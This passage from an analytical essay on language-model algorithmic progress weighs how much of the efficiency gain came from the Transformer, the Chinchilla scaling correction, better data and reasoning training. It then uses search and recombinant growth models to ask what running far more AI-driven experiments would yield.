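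Hoffmann and colleagues revised this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute should go to a model with about 3.2 times the parameters, trained on about 3.2 times the text. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion for the earlier model Gopher, and about four times as much training text. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists other groups that also found roughly equal growth, although one of them found that the best ratio of text to parameters depends on text quality.

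The original rule went wrong partly because Kaplan et al. didn't count the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. This table makes up a large part of a small model but a tiny part of a large one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and without counting embedding parameters, and obtained exponents close to Kaplan's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced a Kaplan-style law in real training runs by copying Kaplan's choices, including a warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, however small.

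Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain from the correction without training any models. They assume the Chinchilla scaling law is true, work out the loss that Kaplan's allocation would give, and find how much compute the best allocation would need to reach the same loss. Their formulas give the following values.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan allocation | Chinchilla allocation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
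| 10^16 | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.01 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

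The two rules agree near 10^19 FLOP, where the correction makes almost no difference. Kaplan's rule recommends models that are too small below that point and too large above it, and the waste increases the further the budget is from that point. The gain therefore depends on scale, even though the correction doesn't change the exponent of a well-trained Transformer. It grows because developers kept applying a slightly wrong rule to larger budgets. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the gain at a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time, which agrees well with the formula at 10^22 FLOP.

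### The total at the 2023 budget

To turn gains that depend on compute into a history, Gundlach and colleagues need a typical training budget for each year, which they take from the growth trend among notable models. For 2023 this is slightly more than 10^22 FLOP. At that budget the gains are

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

or 3,360 before rounding. The 352 belongs to the step from the LSTM to a Transformer trained under Kaplan's rule and the 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction. The scale-invariant changes supply the 2.6. About 2 of this is an estimate from the literature for mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so that a model can have more parameters without a matching rise in compute. The small changes between the Retro and modern Transformers contribute the remaining 1.3.

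The natural logarithms of the three factors are 5.86, 1.31 and 0.96, which add up to 8.13. The step from LSTM to Transformer therefore accounts for 72% of this total, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and everything else for 12%. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

How the 88% divides between the two changes depends partly on an accounting choice. The experiments compare the LSTM with a Retro Transformer that has plenty of text, and the gain at the 2023 budget is a factor of about 1,300. Nobody trained the "Kaplan Transformer" in this calculation. Gundlach and colleagues divide the 1,300 by 3.7 to represent a Transformer with the wrong allocation, then multiply by 3.7 again to represent the correction. An error in the 3.7 would shift credit between the two changes without affecting the total or the 88%. Kaplan's rule also appeared three years after the Transformer,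 so part of what counts as progress here is recovery from a mistake. Crediting the Transformer with the whole 1,300 would leave one dominant innovation instead of two.

The total gain also depends heavily on the growth of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025. The gain was 21,400-fold at the compute developers actually used, but would have been only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The revised curves show a similar difference for 2023, with a gain of 3,360-fold at the actual compute budget and about 160-fold at 10^18 FLOP. The Transformer is still the largest innovation at the smaller scale, accounting for about 80% of the logarithmic gain.

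A gain of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Better data, which the experiments do not test, could explain the gap, as could better tokenizers or many small innovations that nobody has measured. If small innovations explained all of it, the two large changes would account for 72% of the progress instead of 88%. But the estimate of 22,000 may be far too high, in which case there may be no gap.

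### The choice of reference model

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts, trained with more compute each year but without any new algorithmic discoveries. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with a Transformer without mixture of experts, they are always twice as efficient, so the measured growth is zero.

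The 63% follows almost directly from the curves. Compute in the frontier trend grows 4.2-fold a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.33, so the advantage rises by about 60% a year (4.2^0.33 ≈ 1.6). A rapid rate measured this way mainly reflects how badly an LSTM would do at modern scale, and it would continue even if algorithmic research stopped while budgets kept growing.

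The measured gain also depends on which of the two models is given the fixed compute budget. On the published curves, an LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Retro Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, a 1,300-fold gain. But if the LSTM is trained with 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer could match it with about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a 220-fold gain. Both gains are correct readings of the same curves, and they would be equal if the innovation were scale-invariant.

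This kind of dependence is hard to detect in historical data on published models. Compute rose over time throughout the period, so a steady stream of new ideas and a few ideas that improve with scale would produce similar data. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their statistical model in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time. These fitted slightly worse than their preferred version, in which progress depends only on the date. They explained 88% to 91% of the variation in new data, against about 91% for the preferred version.

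An innovation can also be large without having sudden effects. Forethought points out that, on the first version's curves, the Transformer improved efficiency about 91-fold at 2017 levels of compute. Most of its later value arrived gradually, as compute budgets grew. A graph of efficiency over time would therefore look smooth even though one idea supplied most of the rise.

### How well the result holds up

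The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. According to the essay from Epoch AI, the first version used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, to infer gains at up to 10^23. The essay describes this as a heroic extrapolation, over five orders of magnitude. The claim that a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 1,300 times as much compute requires extending the LSTM's curve to about 10^25 FLOP, some eight orders of magnitude beyond the runs.

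The models were so small that their vocabulary (embedding) tables held a large share of their parameters. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, of which 19.3 million were in its vocabulary table, with 50,257 entries of 384 numbers each. The recurrent part of the network, which makes it an LSTM, had only about 1.2 million parameters, or 6% of the total. In the largest Transformers, the vocabulary table held about 44%. These proportions would be very different in a model with billions of parameters, and the exponents might not stay the same. Embedding parameters and small scale also led Kaplan and colleagues to get a different exponent wrong.

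Some direct evidence suggests that exponents change with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits its loss curves with two exponents, a steep one for small models and a gentler one, about 0.03, for large models. The steep exponent varies somewhat between optimizers, but the gentler one is nearly the same for all of them. This result concerns optimizers, and the fit has a different form from that of Gundlach and colleagues, so the numbers are not comparable. But if architectures behaved the same way, the Transformer's advantage would stop growing at some point, and the real total would be well below 3,360.

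Gundlach and colleagues test how much the scaling exponents matter by widening and narrowing the gap between those of the LSTM and the Transformer by 25%. If they hold the losses fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they have measurements, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they change only the exponent, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also changes the losses within the measured range, which contradicts the experiments. The shares vary much less than the total. With the other gains left at 2.6, the two scale-dependent changes would account for about 85% of the log gain at a total of 485 and about 91% at 35,860. Even at a total of 17 they would account for about two thirds, but most of that would come from the Chinchilla correction.

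The small changes may not be exactly scale-invariant. The exponents of the Retro and modern Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, are close but differ by more than the reported statistical error of at most 0.001. Taken literally, they imply that the modern design's advantage grows by another factor of about 1.9 over six orders of magnitude. This would raise the total to around 6,200 and lower the share of the two large changes to 82%, but the main conclusion would still hold.

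Poor tuning of the LSTM could exaggerate the gap. To avoid this, Gundlach and colleagues started from a strong 2017 LSTM recipe and ran separate searches for the learning rate. They also removed dropout, a form of regularization, and this lowered one test model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A two-layer version did worse at every scale. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas many researchers have worked on Transformers for years. They note that researchers long regarded SGD as inherently inferior to Adam for Transformers, until a study with better settings found only a very small difference. Better settings might also help the LSTM, but to remove most of the gap they would have to improve the exponent and not just the loss at one size.

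The analysis also stops in 2023, and its assumed gain of 2 from mixture of experts already looks dated. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain increases with compute, with estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total gain to about 11,800. The Transformer would then account for 63% of the log gain, mixture of experts for 21%, and the Chinchilla correction for 14%.

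Researchers are still finding changes that improve the scaling exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a method that enlarges the model during training. At 10^20 FLOP, it reaches the loss of a standard Transformer with 1.55 times less compute, and this advantage grows with scale. Another change in the paper, which normalizes the output of the first layers and feeds it back in later, needs 1.25 times less compute at the same scale, and its advantage also grows. These gains are modest so far, but they suggest that scale-dependent innovations vary in size, and that the smaller ones may have had too little effect to be noticed in earlier work.

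### Whether two large items reveal a tail

One innovation accounts for 72% of the log gain, which looks like strong evidence that the gains are heavy-tailed even on a log scale, a stricter condition. The history for 2023 has seven items: the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction, mixture of experts and the four small changes between the Retro and modern designs. As a rough test, if their log gains came from an exponential distribution, the largest would make up 72% or more of the total only about one time in 300.

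The result of this test depends on the amount of compute. At the small scale of the ablations, the move from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer gives a gain of about 6. Adding the six gains in the ablation table again makes seven items, and the largest accounts for about half of the total. Under an exponential distribution, a share that large would occur about one time in ten, so it is not unusual. The Transformer is the largest item at both scales, but it is an extreme outlier only in the extrapolated figures.

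The distribution also depends on what counts as one innovation. The Transformer combined several ideas, including direct connections between all positions in a text and parallel processing of whole passages. If three ideas had contributed equally to its log gain, each would account for 24% of the total, and the list would have nine items. The largest share would then be smaller than the 31% that the largest of nine items averages under an exponential law. Nobody has separated these contributions at scale, and there may be no unique way to do so, because the parts of a design can depend on one another.

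Even if the list and the gains were exact, two large innovations would not be enough to determine how quickly the tail falls. Suppose the tail follows a Pareto law with a known starting point, and the two innovations give an estimated exponent of 1.16, the value behind the 80/20 rule. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 3.2. At the upper end, the top fifth of innovations would account for a third of the total gain. At the lower end, the mean would be infinite, and the largest innovation would usually contribute more than all the others combined.

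## What the language-model figures leave out

The Transformer's 72% is a share of the training compute needed to reach a given loss on a fixed kind of text. This measure leaves out better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and training after the main run. It also leaves out methods that make a large run possible without lowering its FLOP count. If the missing gains are large and came in many small steps, progress was less concentrated than the ablations suggest.

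### Better data or better models

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He compares two families of open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3, whose architecture and training setup he describes as practically identical. Qwen3 nevertheless performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

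He describes this evidence as "theoretically just vibes", and the comparison of the two models isn't controlled, since Qwen3 was also trained on more data. Part of Qwen3's advantage comes from data aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 probably still retains more obscure information, such as the content of forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test for that.

Millidge proposed a better test, which is to train old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. A larger experiment of this kind was published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published model recipe and one public body of text, or corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained combinations of these with up to 10^19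 FLOP. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, changing the corpus gave a gain of 12.0 and changing the recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

The two gains don't simply multiply. Their product is 44, but the measured gain from changing both together was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, and even the top of its error range gives only about 20-fold. If they did multiply, data would account for 66% of the log gain. Instead, its share depends on which change comes first, though it is the larger share either way. If the data improves first, it supplies a factor of 12, or 92% of the log gain, and the new recipe adds a factor of only 1.25. If the recipe improves first, the data adds a factor of about 4, or 52% of the log gain.

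The researchers nevertheless concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores. This result is compatible with the shortfall, because effects that add in test scores need not multiply in compute. The grid used only one run per combination, so it can't separate interaction from noise. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* provides some independent support. It reports that a method for enlarging models during training improved the scaling exponent by 0.0055 on one corpus and 0.0051 on another.

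The comparison begins in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, so none of this shows that data mattered more than the Transformer. The researchers also chose the best model size for every recipe and budget, which removes the effect of the error in Kaplan's rule. The experiment therefore excludes both of the innovations that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' account, and the factor of 3.7 measures roughly the same kind of small change as the ablations did.

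It is also unclear how far the data result extends to larger models. A small model has little capacity, so each poor document does more harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. On the other hand, the experiment covers only the collection and selection of existing text. It omits synthetic data and demonstrations by paid experts, which might matter much more on tests of programming or advanced mathematics.

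### Whether data work comes in small steps

A 12.0-fold gain over six years averages 1.51-fold a year, within the range of the small architectural changes. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* projects that training on the web corpus FineWeb takes about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as training on FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content, to reach GPT-3's scores on a set of tests. Six improvements of that size would be enough for the whole twelvefold gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the comparison's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new corpus.

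These figures suggest many modest steps, but they compare finished corpora, each of which may combine several changes. A new corpus might have better text extraction from web pages, better removal of duplicates, and a classifier that predicts which documents will improve a model, and one of these changes could account for most of the gain. Not every yearly step was an improvement. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such documents help little with easy questions in ordinary English.

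Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quantity of data, its quality, and its coverage of different skills. When new data extends coverage, the measured size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Suppose a company pays former bankers to record how they build financial models in a spreadsheet. The recordings might greatly improve a model's results on that task but barely change its average score across a hundred unrelated tasks. A thousand such purchases would look like a thousand small steps on the broad average, but like one large step on each narrow test.

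Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a single idea with a large effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A company also cannot surpass its best model simply by distilling it, so the gain is better evidence of progress in low-compute models than in frontier ones.

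Text selection and filtering probably advanced mostly by modest steps, which an experimenter can test one at a time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that such steps would suit automated researchers. The case is weaker for data work as a whole.

### Five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes divides progress into five categories, of which data is one.

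| Category | Examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Transformer, mixture of experts, optimizers | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and good settings for it |
| Long context | Ways to store less information about earlier text | Very important, but no figure |
| Optimizations for a particular setup | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, but with a ceiling |
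| Data | Expert demonstrations, synthetic text, distillation | Important, but no firm figure |
| Changes not really measurable as efficiency | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

Byrnes's figure of 10 combines a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and about 2 for newer methods they did not examine. Multiplying the highest values gives 9. Over about eight years, a tenfold gain works out to roughly 30% a year, far below the usual estimates of total progress. Byrnes first guessed a factor of 3 to 5 and raised it after readers objected.

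He argues that optimizations have a ceiling because they can only bring a given training method closer to what the hardware allows. A chip can't use more than 100% of its capacity, and a number can't take up less than one bit. A reader supplied figures that partly support him. Published training runs used 30% of their chips' peak capacity in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 39% in 2025, with a high of 55% in 2024. Much of the engineering work in these years only offset the growing communication losses of larger clusters, as in his example of double counting.

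The same reader listed many innovations missing from the ablations and estimated that the field has more than 40. One of the missing innovations, the optimizer Muon, may be worth a factor of 2 on its own. A co-author of the ablation study replied that several of them came after 2023, where the study's coverage ends, and another commenter objected that the study was done at small scale. There may therefore be more small innovations than the study covered, and some larger ones whose effects appear only at scale.

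Even a large gap in efficiency can be hard to attribute to a cause, as a dispute over DeepMind's older model Gopher shows. The reader pointed out that Gopher matched two later model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about a tenth of the compute. It did so despite following Kaplan's rule, and no method in the Gopher paper obviously explains the result. Byrnes suggested that the cause was the training data, which contained about twenty times as much text from books, but allowed that DeepMind might have had better settings or unpublished methods.

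Such differences between companies may be a large part of the total. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the smallest training run able to score about 17% on a benchmark fell from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, a reduction of about 50-fold. Methods specific to one company and progress shared by all companies contributed roughly equally, which on a log scale would be a factor of about 7 each. The regression behind this estimate doesn't show whether the company's factor came from one valuable secret or fifty small ones.

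Byrnes checks his categories against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizations and 8 for data. Excluding hardware, data would account for 45% of the gain on a log scale and learning algorithms for 35%. But he chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, and many other combinations would also fit.

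### Gains that a count of FLOP misses

FlashAttention is the simplest example of a useful innovation with a compute-equivalent gain of 1. It performs the attention calculation in blocks that fit into a chip's fastest memory, which avoids slow data transfers. The standard count of arithmetic operations stays the same, but some training setups run about three times as fast.

The benefit of stable training is harder to express as a number. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with the older optimizer, SGD, when each update used more than 128 text samples. They also note that RMSNorm makes training more reliable, though its gain in their ablations was only 1.09. A method like this may save a few per cent of the compute at a small scale, but it may also produce a usable model from a run that would otherwise fail.

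If the older method can't reach a given result with any amount of compute, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite or undefined. Log shares can't include such innovations, because one infinite gain would make up 100% of the log total. Long context raises the same problem. If a task requires a model to read a whole book at once, more training would not help a model that can hold only a chapter. The original Transformer needed so much memory for long texts that its chips would have been mostly idle. A method from 2019 reduced the memory needed but made the model somewhat worse, and later versions recovered most of the loss.

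Some innovations, such as instruction tuning (the method behind InstructGPT) and retrieval, change what a model does with knowledge it already has. In retrieval, a model looks up relevant documents before it answers. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) reports that letting models search standard training corpora improved their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as much as using about five times the training compute. The loss from pre-training, the main training run on general text, would not show this gain because retrieval happens afterwards.

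The most important recent case is reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Byrnes doesn't count this as an efficiency gain, but a commenter replied that it fits the usual definition, since a smaller model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve of test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

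On a log scale, about half of this gain seems to come from the training and half from letting the model write more before it answers, which would be a factor of about 3 for each. Writing more takes extra computation every time the model answers, and extended thinking made the Claude model's output 10 to 20 times as long. The estimate also relies on guesses about which models share a base. The gain varies between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains were in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

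Epoch AI calls the gain from reasoning plausibly larger than that of the Transformer. This is true if the Transformer's gain is about 7-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, but not if it is several hundred-fold at the scale of 2023. Other innovations in this area are also of medium size. Epoch AI's summary lists gains of 5-fold to 30-fold for most individual methods applied after pre-training, although each figure applies only to the tests on which that method helps.

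### The choice of unit

Adding the data and reasoning figures to the ablation account gives a rough idea of how much a wider count could change the shares. The last three columns give log shares.

| Item | Gain | Original account | With data | With data and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% | 55% | 45% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| Other model changes | 2.6 | 12% | 9% | 7% |
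| Data | 12.0 | – | 23% | 19% |
| Reasoning | 10 | – | – | 18% |

The five gains come from different tests, years and amounts of compute, so their product would not be a real measure of efficiency. The Transformer is still the largest item by a wide margin, though its share falls below half. Large gains from long context or unpublished methods would lower that share further.

The shares also depend on how finely each item is divided, as the hypothetical split of the Transformer into three ideas showed. Split into four equal parts, its 352-fold gain would become four 4.3-fold gains, each barely larger than the Chinchilla correction and accounting for 18% of the original log total instead of 72%. The table also lists data as one item with a gain of 12, but if it were split into six equal steps, each would account for only about 3% of the widest total.

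Splitting an innovation into parts is reasonable if each part improves the old system on its own and gives about the same gain in whatever order the parts are added. Removing duplicates from a corpus and filtering out spam may come close to this, since each helps without the other and different people could discover them years apart.

Dividing the credit between the parts is not reasonable if they are useless alone. Suppose that A and B each give no gain by themselves but a tenfold gain together. Whichever is added second then appears to deserve all the credit. Two factors of about 3.2 multiply to ten, but no experiment would show a 3.2-fold gain from adding either part. A and B are therefore one innovation, even if two people invented them.

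Reinforcement learning for reasoning is somewhat like this. As a commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out, the problems used for this training would be useless without the training method. The method also needs a capable model to start from. Beren observes that it began to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to solve some problems by themselves, which gave the training some successes to reinforce. The tenfold gain therefore can't be credited to data, algorithms or scale alone, just as it couldn't be credited to A or B alone.

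Many innovations lie between these extremes. If each of four parts of the Transformer gave a gain of 1.5 alone, their separate gains would multiply to about 5, and the remaining factor of 70 would come from combining them. The parts individually would account for only 28% of the total gain on a log scale. An experimenter who tried one part at a time would see four modest improvements and no sign of the much larger gain from using them together.

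## What the tail implies for running many experiments

An AI system might run 10,000 experiments in the time a human team needs for 100. Even if each experiment revealed an idea's full value, the extra 9,900 could be nearly useless or extremely useful, depending on how heavy the upper tail of the distribution of idea values is, whether gains can be combined, and whether the system would ever propose the best ideas.

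### The best of many draws

The simplest model treats every experiment as an independent draw from one fixed distribution and assumes that the researcher keeps only the best result. Write S(x) for the chance that a single draw exceeds x. About N × S(x) of N draws will exceed x, so the best one typically lies near the value where this number falls to one:

S(best) ≈ 1/N.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves an exact version. All N draws fall below x with probability (1 − S(x))^N. When S(x) = c/N, this is the probability that N × S(best) exceeds c, and it equals (1 − c/N)^N, which tends to e^(−c) as N grows. So for any continuous distribution of values, N × S(best) converges to an exponential distribution with mean 1.

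The best value among N draws depends on the shape of the tail. For an exponential law with mean μ, setting e^(−x/μ) equal to 1/N gives μ ln N. For a Pareto law with smallest value m, setting (m/x)^α equal to 1/N gives m × N^(1/α). The tail of a normal distribution falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), with x in standard deviations, which gives √(2 ln N). This last formula is somewhat high for small samples. For 100 draws it gives 3.0 standard deviations, while the true average of the best value is 2.5.

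| Law | Growth of the best value | Average best of 100 draws | Average best of 10,000 draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(2 ln N) | 2.5 standard deviations | 3.9 standard deviations | 1.5 |
| Exponential | ln N | 5.2 means | 9.8 means | 1.9 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | N^(1/2) | 18 times the smallest value | 177 times the smallest value | 10 |

A lognormal law with σ = 1 lies in between, and its typical best value roughly quadruples.

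In this model, running huge numbers of experiments is a good way to make progress when progress depends on rare, important ideas, because a large sample is most useful when rare values are very large. Running a hundred times as many experiments improves the best result by about half if results follow a normal distribution, and tenfold if they follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2.

The tail affects how much each new best result improves on the last, but not how often one appears. The number of these records grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so the draws from the 101st to the 10,000th add about 4.6 records on average under any distribution. Under an exponential law, each record beats the previous one by the distribution's mean on average, however high the previous one was, so 4.6 records add 4.6 times the mean. Under a Pareto law with an exponent of 2, each record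 adds an average of 0.5 to the natural logarithm of the best value, so 4.6 records add 2.3, which multiplies the best value by ten. Under a normal law, the margins shrink as the record rises, and 4.6 records add only 1.3 standard deviations.

The factor of ten applies to raw values. If compute-equivalent gains follow a Pareto law with an exponent of 2, their logarithms follow an exponential law, and going from 100 to 10,000 experiments raises the best log gain only from 2.6 to 4.9. The best log gain would rise tenfold only if the log gains themselves had a Pareto tail. In that case, if the best of 100 experiments gave a threefold gain, the best of 10,000 would give a gain of about 3^10, or 59,000, which is more than twice Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the total gain from 2014 to 2023.

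### When gains stack

Keeping only the best result makes sense when a model can use only one of the ideas tested. If a lab tests 100 optimizers for the same job, it benefits only from the best of them. But a better optimizer, a better position encoding and a better filter for the training text can all go into the same model, and their log gains roughly add up.

When gains stack, the average value of an idea matters more than the tail. Suppose log gains are normally distributed around zero and a lab keeps only the changes that help. Each test then adds 0.4 standard deviations on average, so 100 tests add 40 and 10,000 tests add about 4,000. The total rises a hundredfold, while the best single result rises by half. For any distribution with a finite mean, the total grows in proportion to the number of tests. If the mean is infinite, the total grows even faster because the largest gains dominate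 it. At a Pareto exponent of 0.8, running a hundred times as many tests raises both the total and the best result about 316-fold.

Most research mixes competition and stacking. If a model has 100 components and every idea replaces one of them, one test per component gives a total of 40 standard deviations, as before. With 100 tests per component, the best replacement for each is worth 2.5 standard deviations, or 250 in total. A hundredfold increase in experiments therefore produces about six times as much log progress. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that changes to different components do not interfere with each other, and in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments they seemed to.

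The NanoGPT speedrun is a real case where stacking seems to dominate. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on fixed hardware. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, studied the records set since January 2025. Training time fell by 57% through many contributions, none larger than 8%. METR estimates that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record. This figure showed no clear trend as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The estimate is uncertain, and METR doubts that it would stay constant over a wider range. Still, steady percentage gains per hour of work are easier to explain if contributors keep adding compatible improvements than if they are all looking for one best idea.

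### Growth models built on search

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used the search for a best draw to explain why the number of researchers in American industry had risen sharply over forty years while the number of patents stayed roughly constant and productivity growth neither rose nor fell. In Kortum's model, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and the economy uses the best technique for each good. A new technique earns a patent only if it beats all earlier ones. Whatever the distribution, the Kth draw does this with probability 1/K, so the total number of draws has to grow exponentially to keep patents arriving at a constant rate.

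Steady productivity growth requires a further condition. If patents arrive at a constant rate, productivity grows by a constant percentage only if the average patent improves on the previous technique by the same percentage, however advanced that technique already is. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, looks for the search distribution that keeps the whole range of percentage improvements the same. Set the smallest value to 1. Among draws that beat the current best, x, the share that beat it by a factor of at least y is S(xy)/S(x). For this share not to depend on x, it must equal S(y), so

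S(xy) = S(x) × S(y).

For a continuous distribution, only a power function, S(x) = x^(−α), the Pareto law, satisfies this equation. The productivity of the best technique then grows at 1/α times the growth rate of the total number of draws. If the number of draws grows by 4% a year and α is 2, productivity grows by about 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws would add a fixed amount to productivity each year, so its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

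Even with a Pareto tail, extra draws may bring only small rewards. In Kortum's model, 1/α is also the percentage by which productivity rises when the stock of past research rises by 1%. He notes that econometric estimates of this figure are generally below 0.1, which would put α above 10. A hundredfold increase in draws would then improve the best technique by less than 60%. These estimates come from industrial research and may not apply well to AI, but they show that the size of the exponent matters as much as the type of tail.

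Kortum's model treats every technique as a fresh draw, but many inventions combine earlier ones. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural station crosses existing plant varieties. Possible combinations multiply so quickly that, Weitzman concludes, growth is ultimately limited by society's ability to process new ideas into usable form rather than by the supply of possible ideas.

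Jones combines the two approaches. In his model, a recipe either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Each recipe's value is an independent draw from a thin-tailed distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe it has evaluated. If the distribution is exponential, the best of the 1,024 recipes from ten ingredients averages 7.5 times the mean value. With twenty ingredients, there are about a million recipes, and the best averages 14.4 times the mean. Doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the best value because the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, so does the value of the best recipe, even without a Pareto tail. A normal distribution gives half that growth rate. A lognormal tail is too heavy for steady growth, so the growth rate keeps rising.

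Steady growth can therefore come from a constant flow of large improvements, as in Kortum's model, or from a rising flow of small ones, as in Jones's. Jones argues that patent data favour small improvements, since the number of US patents granted each year has risen greatly over the long run, to 390,000 in 2019. Counts of breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen too. This evidence is modest because, as Jones cautions, the meaning of a patent has changed over time.

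Jones also assumes that researchers can evaluate an enormous number of recipes. The twenty-first ingredient adds about a million new recipes, and the thirty-first adds about a billion. A lab with 40 candidate changes to a language model faces the same problem. A system running a thousand experiments a day could test all 780 possible pairs in less than a day, but it would need about three million years to test all 1.1 trillion combinations of any size. In his slides on the paper, Jones suggests that perhaps only the good ideas take much time, and he compares researchers to chess players, who find strong lines among a rapidly growing number of possibilities. If so, most of a researcher's work is deciding which combinations not to test.

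### Three ways taste can help

Research taste is skill in choosing problems and experiments and in interpreting the results. In a search model, a researcher with good taste might pick better from a given set of ideas, have better ideas on average, or have a wider range of ideas, including some that nobody else would propose. These three abilities have different effects when experiments become cheap.

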